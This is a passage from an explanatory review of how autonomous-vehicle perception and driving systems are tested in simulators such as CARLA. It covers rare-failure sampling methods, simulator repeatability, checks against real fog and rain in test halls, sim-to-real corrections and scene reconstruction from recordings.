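The rigs differ in their labels as well as their cameras. Bader and colleagues label only the objects visible to each rig, so the ten-camera rig has 179,926 labels and the six-camera rig has 159,907. A car visible only to the missing cameras is left out of the six-camera test instead of counting as a miss. The scores therefore measure how well a detector uses the images it gets, but not the effect of blind spots, which also matter for safety.

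In *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used CARLA to cover cars with patterns designed to fool detectors. The most effective pattern lowered average precision by 14.51% on average. They found similar results in different weather, but the part of their dataset with named weather conditions uses only three presets (ClearNoon, ClearNight and WetCloudySunset), none of which has rain or thick fog close to the camera.

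Hiding part of an object can matter as much as changing its surface. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares the miss rates of pedestrian detectors when different joints are hidden. The gap in miss rate averaged 21.1 percentage points for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the head. However, a pedestrian with hidden legs is often behind a vehicle, which may itself make detection harder. A simulator could separate the two effects by placing the same pedestrian behind a car, a hedge and a low wall in turn.

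### Changing one thing in real images

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) used the CARLA simulator because nobody can drive through the same moment twice. It ran each scene three times. The second run changed only the test car's movement, and the third also removed the event the test car had to respond to, such as another car pulling out of a side street.

If the scene is small enough, testers can run a controlled experiment with real objects. For *PaniCar* (2025), researchers put emergency lights on the roof of a parked Ford Fiesta and filmed it from five metres away at five angles, with the lights on and off, giving a full factorial design of ten videos. The four detectors' confidence tended to fluctuate more with the lights on and also depended on the angle.

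Researchers can also edit recordings of real drives. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models brake or steer around a pedestrian or car that suddenly blocks the road. It draws the obstacle and its shadow into real scenes, at a point the self-driving car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. A separate detector found the obstacles in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so a badly drawn obstacle is unlikely to explain a driving model's failure to react. The check doesn't show whether the driving model itself detected the obstacle.

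AI image editors can change more of a picture, but they may change things that the tester wanted to keep. *SparseWAM* (2026) used one to add pedestrians to daytime street images and to change the scenes to night or rain. Two people then inspected every edited image to check that the road, the other vehicles and the viewpoint had not changed. *What Do They See?* (2026) used a similar tool to remove objects from nuScenes images one at a time. In a simulator, a script can check the positions of all the objects, so nobody has to compare thousands of image pairs by eye.

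### Failures that fall between grid points

These experiments work only if the tester knows which values to try, because a grid can miss a failure that occurs in a narrow range. Suppose a detector stops detecting objects when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 5 degrees of the direction of travel. The NIST grid included no sun elevations between −10 and 23 degrees, so it could not have found this failure.

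If a tester picks the sun's position at random, with heights from 0 to 90 degrees, then 10/360 × 10/90, or about 0.3%, of the runs fall in the dangerous zone. A thousand runs have a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling also gives every setting a new value in each run, whereas a grid with three levels reuses the same three values. But if the failure also requires a kind of car that appears in only one scene in a hundred, a thousand random runs will probably miss it.

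Adaptive searches use the results so far to choose the next run. Two common methods appear in *D4+* (2025), which looks for dangerous manoeuvres in CARLA. Bayesian optimisation fits a surface to the results, then favours settings where the surface predicts a bad outcome or is very uncertain. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of settings, keeps those with the worst outcomes, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.

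Li and colleagues' search on KITTI photographs with added weather looks for the boundary between passing and failing, not the worst case. Each step tests the detector at the settings expected to settle the most doubtful pass-or-fail decisions. A small error in the predicted score can turn a pass into a fail near the required F1, but even a large error may not matter far from it. To save runs on a new scene, they start from the boundary they found on an earlier scene and correct it.

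### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Finding one failure is easier than estimating how often failures occur. Searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that cause them, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes. To estimate a probability, the tester first has to choose a distribution of conditions. Let X be one complete set of conditions drawn from it, including the weather and the positions of all vehicles, and let f(X) be a safety score that is low when the simulated run is dangerous. The failure probability is

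p = P(f(X) < γ)

where γ is the threshold for failure. The simplest estimate of p is the share of random runs that fail. For a standard error of ε times p, it takes about

N = (1 − p) / (p·ε²)

runs. If one run in 10,000 fails and the tester wants an error of 10%, N is almost a million.

Adaptive multilevel splitting needs fewer runs because it approaches the failures in stages. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if they kept their current speeds and directions, and each run is scored by its shortest time to collision. The tester starts with a few hundred random runs and finds the score that separates the most dangerous tenth from the rest, say 3 seconds. The program replaces the safer runs with copies of the dangerous ones and makes small random changes to the copies. It rejects any change that raises a run's score above 3 seconds, and accepts the others at rates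 that preserve the original distribution of conditions.

The tester now has a full set of varied runs below 3 seconds, and the program takes the most dangerous tenth of those, and so on. If it reaches the failure threshold after four such steps, the estimate is

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

A few hundred runs are enough to estimate each factor of 0.1 fairly well. The method can still miss a whole type of failure if none of the early runs comes close to it.

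### openpilot in sun and rain

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied this method to openpilot, the driver-assistance system that Beck and colleagues later tested on rollers. In each CARLA run, openpilot drove for up to 10 seconds along a one-kilometre stretch of motorway with five other vehicles. Each run had 426 parameters: four for the weather, 18 for the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and 404 for the other drivers' behaviour. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take about 10¹²⁸ runs.

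Norden and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the vehicles touched. This happened in about one run in 10,000. At 20 metres per second, 10,000 runs of 10 seconds cover 2,000 kilometres, so the rate is about one failure per 1,250 miles. They checked the estimate against roughly 160,000 random runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at this rate, so the true rate could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

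For events rarer than one in 1,000, adaptive splitting was more precise than the same number of random runs, with up to ten times less variance. Random runs were better for more common events. A second sampler, trained on the failures already found, needed about a hundredth as many runs as random sampling for the same precision.

The failures formed four clusters, two in sunlight and two in rain, with either a small or a large difference in speed between the vehicles. In one crash, direct sun blinded the camera and openpilot drove into the car ahead. In another, heavy rain made it misjudge the edges of the lane. Planning also contributed to a crash in bright sun, through a problem that testing either the perception or the planning software alone would have missed. The perception software correctly reported that its estimate of the position of the car ahead had become very uncertain, but the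 planning software didn't allow for this and accelerated into that car.

The figure of one in 10,000 depends on the weather that Norden and colleagues chose. Their formula produces rain in about 42% of the runs, always at 70 or more on CARLA's scale of 100, which is heavier than the medium-rain presets and wetter than all but a few motorways. The sun is equally likely to be at any height from 0 to 90 degrees, so it is never night, and fog isn't among the four settings that vary. Because the distribution has too much rain and no night or fog, it is unclear whether the real rate would be higher or lower. The simulated car also had no radar, unlike most cars that use openpilot, because CARLA lacked a radar model at the time.

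### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A learning program disturbs the system's input at each step of a run. It scores more points for more likely disturbances and loses many points if the run ends without a failure, so it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used this method to test LiDAR perception software. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes and added simulated rain, which removes some LiDAR points, shifts others and creates false ones. The search set the rain rate and the random pattern of its effects at each step. The software counted as failing if it lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or mispredicted its path by more than 15 metres. The table gives the share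 of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Rain rate | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 mm per hour | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 20 to 40 mm per hour | 25.1% | 51.2% |

The percentages that Delecki and colleagues call failure rates are the shares of scenes in which the search found at least one failure in up to 2,000 tries. They don't mean that the software fails in a quarter or half of all rainy scenes. If only one in 2,000 random rain patterns causes a failure in a scene, 2,000 random tries will still find a failure 63% of the time.

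The individual failures are more useful to a developer. In one scene, a few misplaced LiDAR points made a car moving straight ahead seem to turn into the test car's lane, which could have caused needless hard braking. In a simpler test without rain, removing 15 points from one vehicle at one moment changed its estimated heading by almost 180 degrees.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the program added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs with adaptive stress testing. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused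 crashes in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but its errors were far more probable and more varied than those from adaptive stress testing.

The 94.6% measures how good the search is at causing crashes. The random runs are a better guide to the truck's safety. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a crash, so the crash rate under these errors is probably below 0.15%. But Warner and colleagues assumed the size of the errors rather than measuring a real sensor in bad weather. The errors grow with distance, to about 2 metres lengthwise for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, which they regard as the most that a safety specification would allow. Their model also draws a new error at every step, whereas fog or glare can hide a car for several seconds. A truck that copes with brief errors around the right position may not cope with losing sight of a car for that long.

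### Scenes written as distributions

All of these methods need a description of the scenes to draw from. Scenic, a programming language that Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets testers write one in a few lines. A script might specify a parked car between 20 and 60 metres ahead, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. Each time the script runs, Scenic picks exact values from the permitted ranges, so one script defines a distribution of scenes. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), Scenic works with CARLA and can test perception alone or a complete driving system.

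Scenic can also randomly set whatever the script leaves out. In an example from *David vs. Goliath* (2025), one script produces four different CARLA scenes. OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard, originally described single scenarios exactly. *VAST* (2026), a testing toolchain, uses Scenic instead because Scenic handles probabilities better. However, random values make it harder to create paired scenes. To compare fog with clear air, the tester has to generate a scene once, save every value and then change only the fog.

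Researchers now also use language models to write the scripts. The system in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns crash reports and traffic rules into scenarios and checks each run against 11 Californian traffic regulations. Testers still generally choose the parameters themselves instead of taking them from crash records, according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026). Any failure probability calculated from a range they chose, such as 20 to 60 metres, therefore depends on a guess.

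### From failures to a failure rate

A simple example shows what a controlled test can and cannot say about the road. A tester runs 1,000 foggy scenes and 1,000 clear ones, and the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in 100 of the foggy scenes and one of the clear ones. In the test as a whole, it fails in 5% of scenes. If fog makes up 1% of real driving, the failure rate is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.2%

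If fog makes up 5% of driving instead of 1%, the overall failure rate is 0.6%, three times as high. The failure rates of 10% in fog and 0.1% without it came from the simulator, but the share of driving that happens in fog has to come from weather records or measurements on the road. Importance sampling does the same calculation for continuous settings. It draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real driving, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this.

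The 10% is an average over foggy scenes, so it also depends on how often each kind of foggy scene occurs on real roads. If the tester put most pedestrians 40 metres away and real pedestrians are usually 15 metres away when it matters, the detector may do much better on the road. The clear-weather figure is uncertain because it rests on a single failure, yet it accounts for half of the 0.2%. The tester should therefore spend the next thousand runs on clear scenes, even though fog looks like the bigger danger.

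Some conclusions don't depend on how often each condition occurs. The rate in this example must lie between 0.1% and 10% whatever the share of fog, and a detector that beats another in every condition is the better choice in any climate. But Li and colleagues found that the ranking of real detectors can change with the weather. When it does, the best choice depends on how often the car will drive in each condition.

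Recorded data could supply some of the missing frequencies. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) describes how to use a Scenic script as a query to find matching stretches of labelled sensor data. With this method, a company that has representative recordings of its own routes could count how often each simulated situation occurs on those routes.

### When the fault is in the simulator

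A search for failures may find flaws in the simulator instead of the detector. If CARLA draws one scene in 10,000 wrongly, the detector's average performance over random scenes hardly changes. But if the detector also genuinely fails in one scene in 10,000, up to half of the failures that a good search finds may be false. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search method can correct for unrealistic graphics.

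CARLA's lighting takes time to adjust, so a search that repeatedly switches between day and night could record failures "at night" in scenes still partly lit as if by day.

The most convincing way to check a simulated failure is to rebuild the scene with real objects, as Leclerc and colleagues did. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares failures found in simulated car interiors with results from reconstructed real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) mentions that Fremont and colleagues re-ran simulated scenarios with a real vehicle. Fog and low sun are harder to arrange, so a tester can instead look for similar moments in recordings, or repeat the simulation with slightly different textures and lighting. If a tiny change makes the failure disappear, it may have been a rendering error, but it could also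 be a real failure that occurs only in a very narrow range of conditions.

False failures waste developers' time, but developers can see them. Leaving the cause of a real failure out of the simulator is more dangerous, because testing then can't reveal that failure. For example, CARLA's fog setting doesn't affect its LiDAR, so no search over that setting will find a case where fog makes the LiDAR miss a car.

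## Whether simulated results repeat and match real measurements

If a detector misses a pedestrian on a simulated foggy street, a developer needs to know whether it would miss one again in the same simulation, and whether it would miss one in real fog. In CARLA, runs with the same setup often end differently when other traffic moves freely. To compare simulation with real conditions, researchers have checked CARLA's sunlight against weather-service data, driven model cars alongside their simulated copies, and filled test halls with artificial fog and rain.

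### Scores, rankings and thresholds

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's results in simulation and its results in the real world. A simulator can give inaccurate scores for detectors and still rank them correctly. This invented example gives the recall of three pedestrian detectors in simulated fog and in real fog of the same visibility.

| Detector | Simulated, 100 m | Real, 100 m | Simulated, 50 m | Real, 50 m |
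|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The simulator ranks the detectors correctly at both visibilities and correctly shows that thicker fog lowers recall. But recall is 0.15 to 0.26 higher in the simulator than in real fog. If the car needs a recall of at least 0.70, all three detectors pass in the simulator at 100 metres, and A also passes at 50 metres. In real fog, only A passes, and only at 100 metres.

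A developer choosing between A and B needs only the correct ranking. A company deciding how thick the fog can get before its cars must stop needs the correct visibility at which recall drops below 0.70. The simulator could give the correct threshold even if the simulated recall were too high in thin fog and too low in thick fog. Estimating how many pedestrians the detector will miss per year requires correct scores in every condition that contributes much to the total.

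Perception tests need a repeatable simulator. If the same scene gives a different result each time, a single run doesn't show which detector is better, and a developer can't tell whether a fix worked.

A search for failures can tolerate larger errors because developers can check each failure it finds. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes false alarms, where a system fails only in simulation, from false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality. A single agreement rate can hide false confidence. Suppose a team tests 100 scenes in simulation and in reality. The system passes both tests in 85 scenes, fails both in five, fails only in simulation in five and fails only in reality in five. The tests agree in 90% of scenes, but the simulator missed half of the real failures.

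Few studies provide the numbers for such a table. Of the 235 studies in that survey, 132 directly compare simulated results with matching real ones, but only eight report how often a system passed or failed, or how often it had to hand back control.

### Fixed time steps and random seeds

A game engine moves its world forward in short time steps, calculating each new position from the previous position and speed. Video games often vary the step length to keep up with real time, so if one frame takes a long time to draw, the next step covers more time. The step length affects the result. For example, the simplest method moves a braking car by its current speed times the step length, then lowers the speed. With this method, a car braking from 20 metres per second would stop 0.5 metres too far forward with steps of 0.05 seconds, and 1 metre too far forward with steps of 0.1 seconds. Real engines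 use other methods, but with variable steps the same simulation can still give different results on a busy computer and an idle one.

Testers can fix the time step, often at 0.05 seconds in CARLA, and make the simulator wait for the driving software before it takes the next step. They can also fix the random seed, which is the starting number for the formula a computer uses to produce "random" numbers. With the same seed, the traffic program draws the same sequence of numbers and should make the same choices.

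Two runs of the same simulation can still differ. The simulation engine shares its work among several processor cores, which may finish in a different order each time. Because computers round their results, adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A tiny change in one car's position may then affect whether another car brakes.

### Identical runs with different results

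Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA 0.9.6 for *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They repeated six short tests at a T-junction 1,000 times each, with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds, while other programs kept the computer up to 95% busy. They calculated how far each car and pedestrian strayed from its average path, and treated a standard deviation of up to 1 cm as acceptable. The table gives the largest standard deviation for any car or pedestrian at any moment.

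| Test | All results | Computer at most 75% busy, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass each other | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision, since the paths after it are unreliable. A perception test often ends before any collision, and a car 30 metres away looks almost the same if it moves by 7 cm. But rare deviations are easy to overlook. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were nearly identical and three deviated by more than 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

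Small deviations matter more when a complete driving system reacts to them. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the driving system TransFuser++ ten times on each of 220 short routes in CARLA 0.9.15. The number of collisions or other violations changed between runs on 96 of the routes (43.6%). In some runs of one motorway route, a neighbouring car got ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash. In another, it was still behind when it changed lanes, and the collision was milder.

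The 43.6% includes routes on which the car failed every run but had one collision in some runs and two in others, so it is not the share of routes on which a pass turned into a fail. Even so, collisions with other vehicles were among the most variable results. Osikowicz and colleagues also mention a known fault in this version of CARLA's collision detection, which may explain some of the variation.

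They also reported that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. This sounds worse than it is, because they calculated it by multiplying the similarities of all 480 sensor readings and driving commands in that time. An average similarity of 99.5% is enough to bring the product below 10%.

On 217 of the 220 routes, the runs differed within the first three sensor readings, so the main cause seems to be how CARLA sets up a scene. Osikowicz and colleagues expect that fixing this would make runs much more repeatable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios changed between runs. The driving system there was also simpler and used no camera images, so the two rates can't be used to compare the simulators fairly.

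*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that results commonly changed between runs, across two simulators and five test set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found changing results in 1% to 5% of tests, depending on what counted as a failure. The researchers left those tests out of their dataset, which makes the remaining results more consistent but may also remove scenes in which the car only just passes or fails.

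When runs aren't repeatable, weather can look harmful even if it has no effect. Suppose a system crashes in 30% of runs of one scene, whatever the weather. If a tester runs the scene once in clear air and once in fog, there is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that the system crashes only in the fog. The tester can reduce this risk by running each version many times and comparing the crash rates. For a test of perception alone, it is simpler to record the traffic once and replay it in every kind of weather, much as Bader and colleagues did for their 14 sets of cameras.

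A simulator can produce exactly the same result on every run and still be wrong each time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows the same lane-keeping software failing in the Donkey and BeamNG simulators but not in Udacity. For any given real road, at least one of those results must be wrong.

### Checking the simulated light and rain

Testers can check a simulator's lighting against real measurements without running a detector. *Luminance Simulation in CARLA under Cloud Coverage* (Ulreich, Moser and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure luminance in CARLA's scenes. Luminance is the amount of visible light that a surface sends in a given direction, such as towards a camera.

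They used the method to compare the ratio of global to diffuse radiation in CARLA with data from the German weather service. Global radiation is all the sunlight that reaches level ground, and diffuse radiation is the part that air and clouds have scattered. If the ground receives 800 watts per square metre and 100 of them are diffuse, the ratio is 8 and shadows are sharp. Under thick cloud, almost all the light is diffuse, so the ratio is close to 1 and shadows disappear.

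Ulreich and colleagues found that CARLA's ratio was similar to the real one under limited conditions, but CARLA did not reproduce how the real ratio varied over time. When the sun comes out from behind a cloud, shadows appear and the camera has to adjust its exposure. A test with a constant cloud setting cannot show whether a detector stops detecting a pedestrian at that moment.

A correct ratio also doesn't guarantee correct brightness, because the ratio would stay the same if CARLA made both kinds of light twice as strong as they should be. Checking the ratio doesn't test street lamps, headlights or reflections from a wet road either.

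Checking a whole simulated camera is harder. According to *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), it would require building digital copies of the scenes that a real camera had photographed. The paper checks the parts instead. It measures the lights and surfaces in a real scene, predicts what a camera would record there, and compares the prediction with the camera's actual data. It also checks the simulated lens against the laws of optics and a lens-design program. Such checks can find a badly modelled lens, but not the effect of something missing from the model, such as dirt on the windscreen.

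The first difficulty with simulated rain is telling which simulator setting corresponds to a real rate such as 20 mm per hour, as Hsiang and Chen (2023) point out in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*. If a detector failed at a setting of 70 in CARLA and at 40 mm per hour on the road, nobody could tell whether the two thresholds agree.

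Researchers have made more progress with LiDAR. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* lists 14 studies that reduce the sim-to-real gap by modelling how a LiDAR works, and some of them model the loss of signal in bad weather. One study fitted its model of wet-road spray to real LiDAR measurements. But only three of the 235 studies used a chamber that produces rain, fog or spray, which means few could test a simulator against weather of known strength.

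### Real fog and rain in a test hall

A weather hall exposes real sensors to real droplets, and its operators can measure the number of droplets. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues describe recordings they released in 2025 from a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They placed a car, a pedestrian dummy and a calibration ball at ten distances, from 5 to 50 metres, in front of a vehicle with stereo cameras and LiDAR.

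At each distance they recorded five rates of rain, from 20 to 100 mm per hour, in a full factorial design of distance and rain using real water. For fog, they filled the hall until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while visibility rose to 100 metres. They also recorded the objects in dry air under normal light, in dim light and in darkness. The dataset has 90 sequences.

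Fadl and colleagues tested two detectors on the camera images, YOLO11x and DETR, both trained on everyday photographs. They discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.5. These are some of the confidence scores for the dummy:

| Condition | Distance to dummy | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm per hour | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm per hour | 50 m | not detected | 0.83 |
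| Rain, 100 mm per hour | 40 m | not detected | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

In rain of 80 mm per hour, YOLO11x stopped detecting the dummy somewhere between 40 and 50 metres. A tester could repeat this test in a simulator and check whether YOLO11x stops detecting the dummy at the same distance. CARLA would probably make the dummy too easy to detect at 50 metres, because it draws raindrops only up to 40 metres ahead of the camera.

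In the thickest fog in the table, the dummy stood at the visibility distance, so by the fog law it should have kept only 5% of its contrast. Both detectors still found it with high confidence. Either 5% is enough for these detectors at close range, or the fog in front of the dummy was thinner than the measurement suggested. The instrument measures visibility in one spot, and fog drifts as it touches the cold floor and walls. Fadl and colleagues therefore advise testers to average its readings over at least 30 seconds.

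DETR found the dummy in heavy rain where YOLO11x did not, but this doesn't prove DETR is the better detector. A cutoff of 0.5 may be stricter for one network than for the other, and YOLO11x might also have found the dummy with a lower cutoff. The study doesn't count false alarms. The scores also come from one motionless dummy, so they are weak evidence of how well either network detects pedestrians in general.

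Some conditions are hard to create indoors. Fadl and colleagues mention that the hall has no wind or dust, and they leave moving targets, headlight reflections and uneven light to future work. The recordings stop at 50 metres and include no low sun behind the fog. They varied the light only in dry air, so the dataset can't show whether fog does more harm at night, though the hall could presumably test that.

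The rain in MuFoRa is also heavier than most rain on the road. Zhang and colleagues class rain above 25 mm per hour as heavy and rain below 4 mm per hour as light. By these thresholds, four of MuFoRa's five rain rates are heavy and none is light.

### One driving system, tested virtually and physically

A missed detection may not change how a car drives, so researchers have to run the same system in simulation and in the real world to find out whether the simulator predicts the driving. Many use model cars because crashing them is cheap and harmless.

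In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi (2025) tested two driving systems on indoor courses with obstacles, using a small car with a camera and LiDAR and a simulated copy of the car, called a digital twin. One system had separate parts for perception and planning, and the other was a single network that turned sensor data into driving commands.

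Each system drove in four kinds of test. In the first, everything but the driving software was simulated. In the second, a real car moved but reacted to virtual surroundings. The third, mixed reality, combined real and virtual surroundings, and in the fourth everything was real. The two intermediate tests help locate the cause of a difference between simulated and real results. If a system passes in full simulation but fails when a real car carries out its commands, the simulated steering or brakes may be better than the real ones. If it fails only with real camera images, the simulated images are the more likely cause. Lambertenghi found that some failures occurred in one kind of test but not another, and traced them to differences in perception, the car's movement or driving behaviour.

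An earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), compared a model car with its digital twin and found critical differences, even though the twin was a faithful copy. But for some test set-ups the simulated outcome matched the physical one, and for others the driving system's uncertainty in the simulator helped to predict what the real car would do. In those cases, developers could skip some physical tests.

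These courses were indoors, without rain, fog or low sun, and a model car brakes and steers differently from a full-size one. Beck and colleagues' full-size car received only CARLA's images, and NIST did not vary the weather in its two real drives. None of these experiments compares how the same car drives in simulated fog and in real fog of the same visibility.

### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

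A simulator with the wrong scores can still help to estimate the right ones, provided that its errors are fairly consistent. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* mentions a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates. The tester runs a small set of scenes both in reality and in simulation, and a much larger set in simulation only. In its general form, the estimate is

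real average + c × (simulated average over all scenes − simulated average over the paired scenes)

where c is a weight that depends on how closely the two kinds of result move together. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in 100 real scenes and 12% in simulated copies of them. Over 10,000 simulated scenes it misses 10%. The 100 scenes were evidently a little harder than average, and with c = 1 the estimate becomes 20% + (10% − 12%) = 18%. The simulator's own figure of 10% is far too low, but that doesn't spoil the estimate.

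With the best weight and many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results across the paired scenes. If ρ is 0.9, 100 real tests are about as informative as 526 would be without the simulator. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth only 110. A developer can therefore put a value on an improvement to the simulator by measuring how much it raises this correlation.

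The paired scenes have to be a fair sample of all the scenes. If the real tests all took place in a hall, their results can't be used to correct the simulator's errors in glare or on a crowded street.

### Whether better-looking images make better tests

The tool in *CARLA2Real* (2024) uses a neural network to make CARLA's images look like those in real driving datasets. It makes materials glossier, improves the lighting, and copies the colours typical of the camera that recorded the real images. The results look more like photographs, but they may be worse for a controlled test because, for most weather presets, the network draws clouds like those in the real dataset it was trained on. A tester comparing two cloud settings may therefore be comparing clouds generated by the network instead of the ones they chose. A network trained on clear days might also thin out the fog.

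The argument for realism is that nobody knows in advance which details a detector relies on. Evidence comes from spacecraft, where engineers have to train on simulated images because there are hardly any labelled photographs from orbit. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) trained a network on 28,000 simulated images to work out which way a satellite is facing, then tested it on photographs of a full mock-up, some in soft, diffuse light and some under a lamp that imitates the sun. The photographs covered the same range of distances as the simulated images, so the difference was in appearance, as the simulator left out bright reflections, hard shadows and overexposed areas.

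The average error in the satellite's estimated orientation was 18 degrees on simulated images, 67 degrees in diffuse light and 88 degrees under the lamp. Random guessing would give about 126 degrees. The network's estimates of its own uncertainty were also unreliable in both kinds of light. Dolgov set error margins that contained the true orientation 90% of the time in simulation, but across the versions he tested, they contained it only 21% to 38% of the time in diffuse light and 9% to 15% under the lamp. A car's planning software may slow the car when perception is uncertain, so a simulator that makes uncertainty estimates look reliable could hide a serious fault.

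Dolgov also lists the top ten entries in a 2019 competition on similar images. Their errors were 2.7 to 40 times higher on real images than on simulated ones, but the two rankings have a correlation of 0.81. The simulated test separated strong entries from weak ones well but was poor at ranking the strongest. The same three entries led on both simulated and real images, in a different order. The winner in simulation came third on real images, with more than three times the error of the entry that came first.

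These networks were trained on simulated images and then applied to real ones, whereas many of the detectors that researchers test in CARLA were trained on photographs. The size of the gap may therefore be quite different for cars, and a detector trained on photographs could even do worse in the simulator than on the road.

Other evidence suggests that only the details a detector uses need to be right. The detectors at NIST, which were trained on photographs, easily recognised CARLA's stop sign in clear weather, although the simulated street clearly does not look real. Dolgov also made crude changes to his training images, such as altering the brightness and adding blur, noise and an artificial patch of glare. These changes did not make the images look real, but they cut the error in diffuse light from 67 to 57 degrees. They made no reliable difference under the lamp. The error on simulated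 images stayed at 18 degrees, so a developer testing only in simulation would have seen no benefit.

Even when rendering is realistic, models can also rely on traces of how the images were made. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained models to spot physical errors in rendered scenes, such as a missing shadow or a wrong reflection. One model scored 64.0% on new scenes made in the same way as its training images. It scored 52.4% when the objects, materials and lighting were new, and 40.8% when the researchers produced the same kinds of error by a different method. Part of the original score therefore came from such traces.

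The same could happen to a detector trained and tested on simulated fog. FogDrive's fog-trained detectors, for example, may score highly partly because its simulated fog is smooth and noise-free. Testing them on MuFoRa's real fog would help check this, at least for cars within 50 metres.

Developers can find out which simulated details matter by changing them one at a time. If a detector scores the same with sharp and soft shadows, more realistic shadows are unlikely to improve the test. If its score changes a lot when the road becomes more reflective, developers should measure how reflective real wet roads are. The differences between Ruiz and colleagues' two families of networks suggest that these findings may not hold for other detectors.

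## Simulators reconstructed or generated from real recordings

A learned simulator gets its images from a model fitted to real recordings. Developers can reconstruct one recorded drive as a 3D scene and render it from new camera positions, or train a video model on many drives and have it generate new ones from a text prompt and a map. The images usually look more like photographs than those from CARLA, whose streets were built by artists. But testers have less control over the light and weather, and detectors often do worse on these images than on real ones, especially when the simulated car leaves the recorded path.

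### From a recorded drive to a 3D scene

Reconstruction starts with the camera images, and usually the LiDAR data, from one drive down a street. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network trained on those images to give the colour and density of any point in the scene. To draw a pixel, the program samples many points along the line of sight and blends their colours, which is slow. Gaussian splatting is faster because it replaces the network with many soft-edged ellipsoids, called splats.

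*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each splat with 14 numbers: three for position, three for size, four for orientation, three for colour and one for opacity. The program places the first splats at the LiDAR points. It then draws the scene from the recorded camera positions, compares the drawings with the photographs and adjusts the numbers until the images match closely. Each moving vehicle has its own splats, which follow a tracked box, so a tester can later move or delete the vehicle.

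The colour C of a pixel is a blend of the splats along the line of sight, from front to back:

C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

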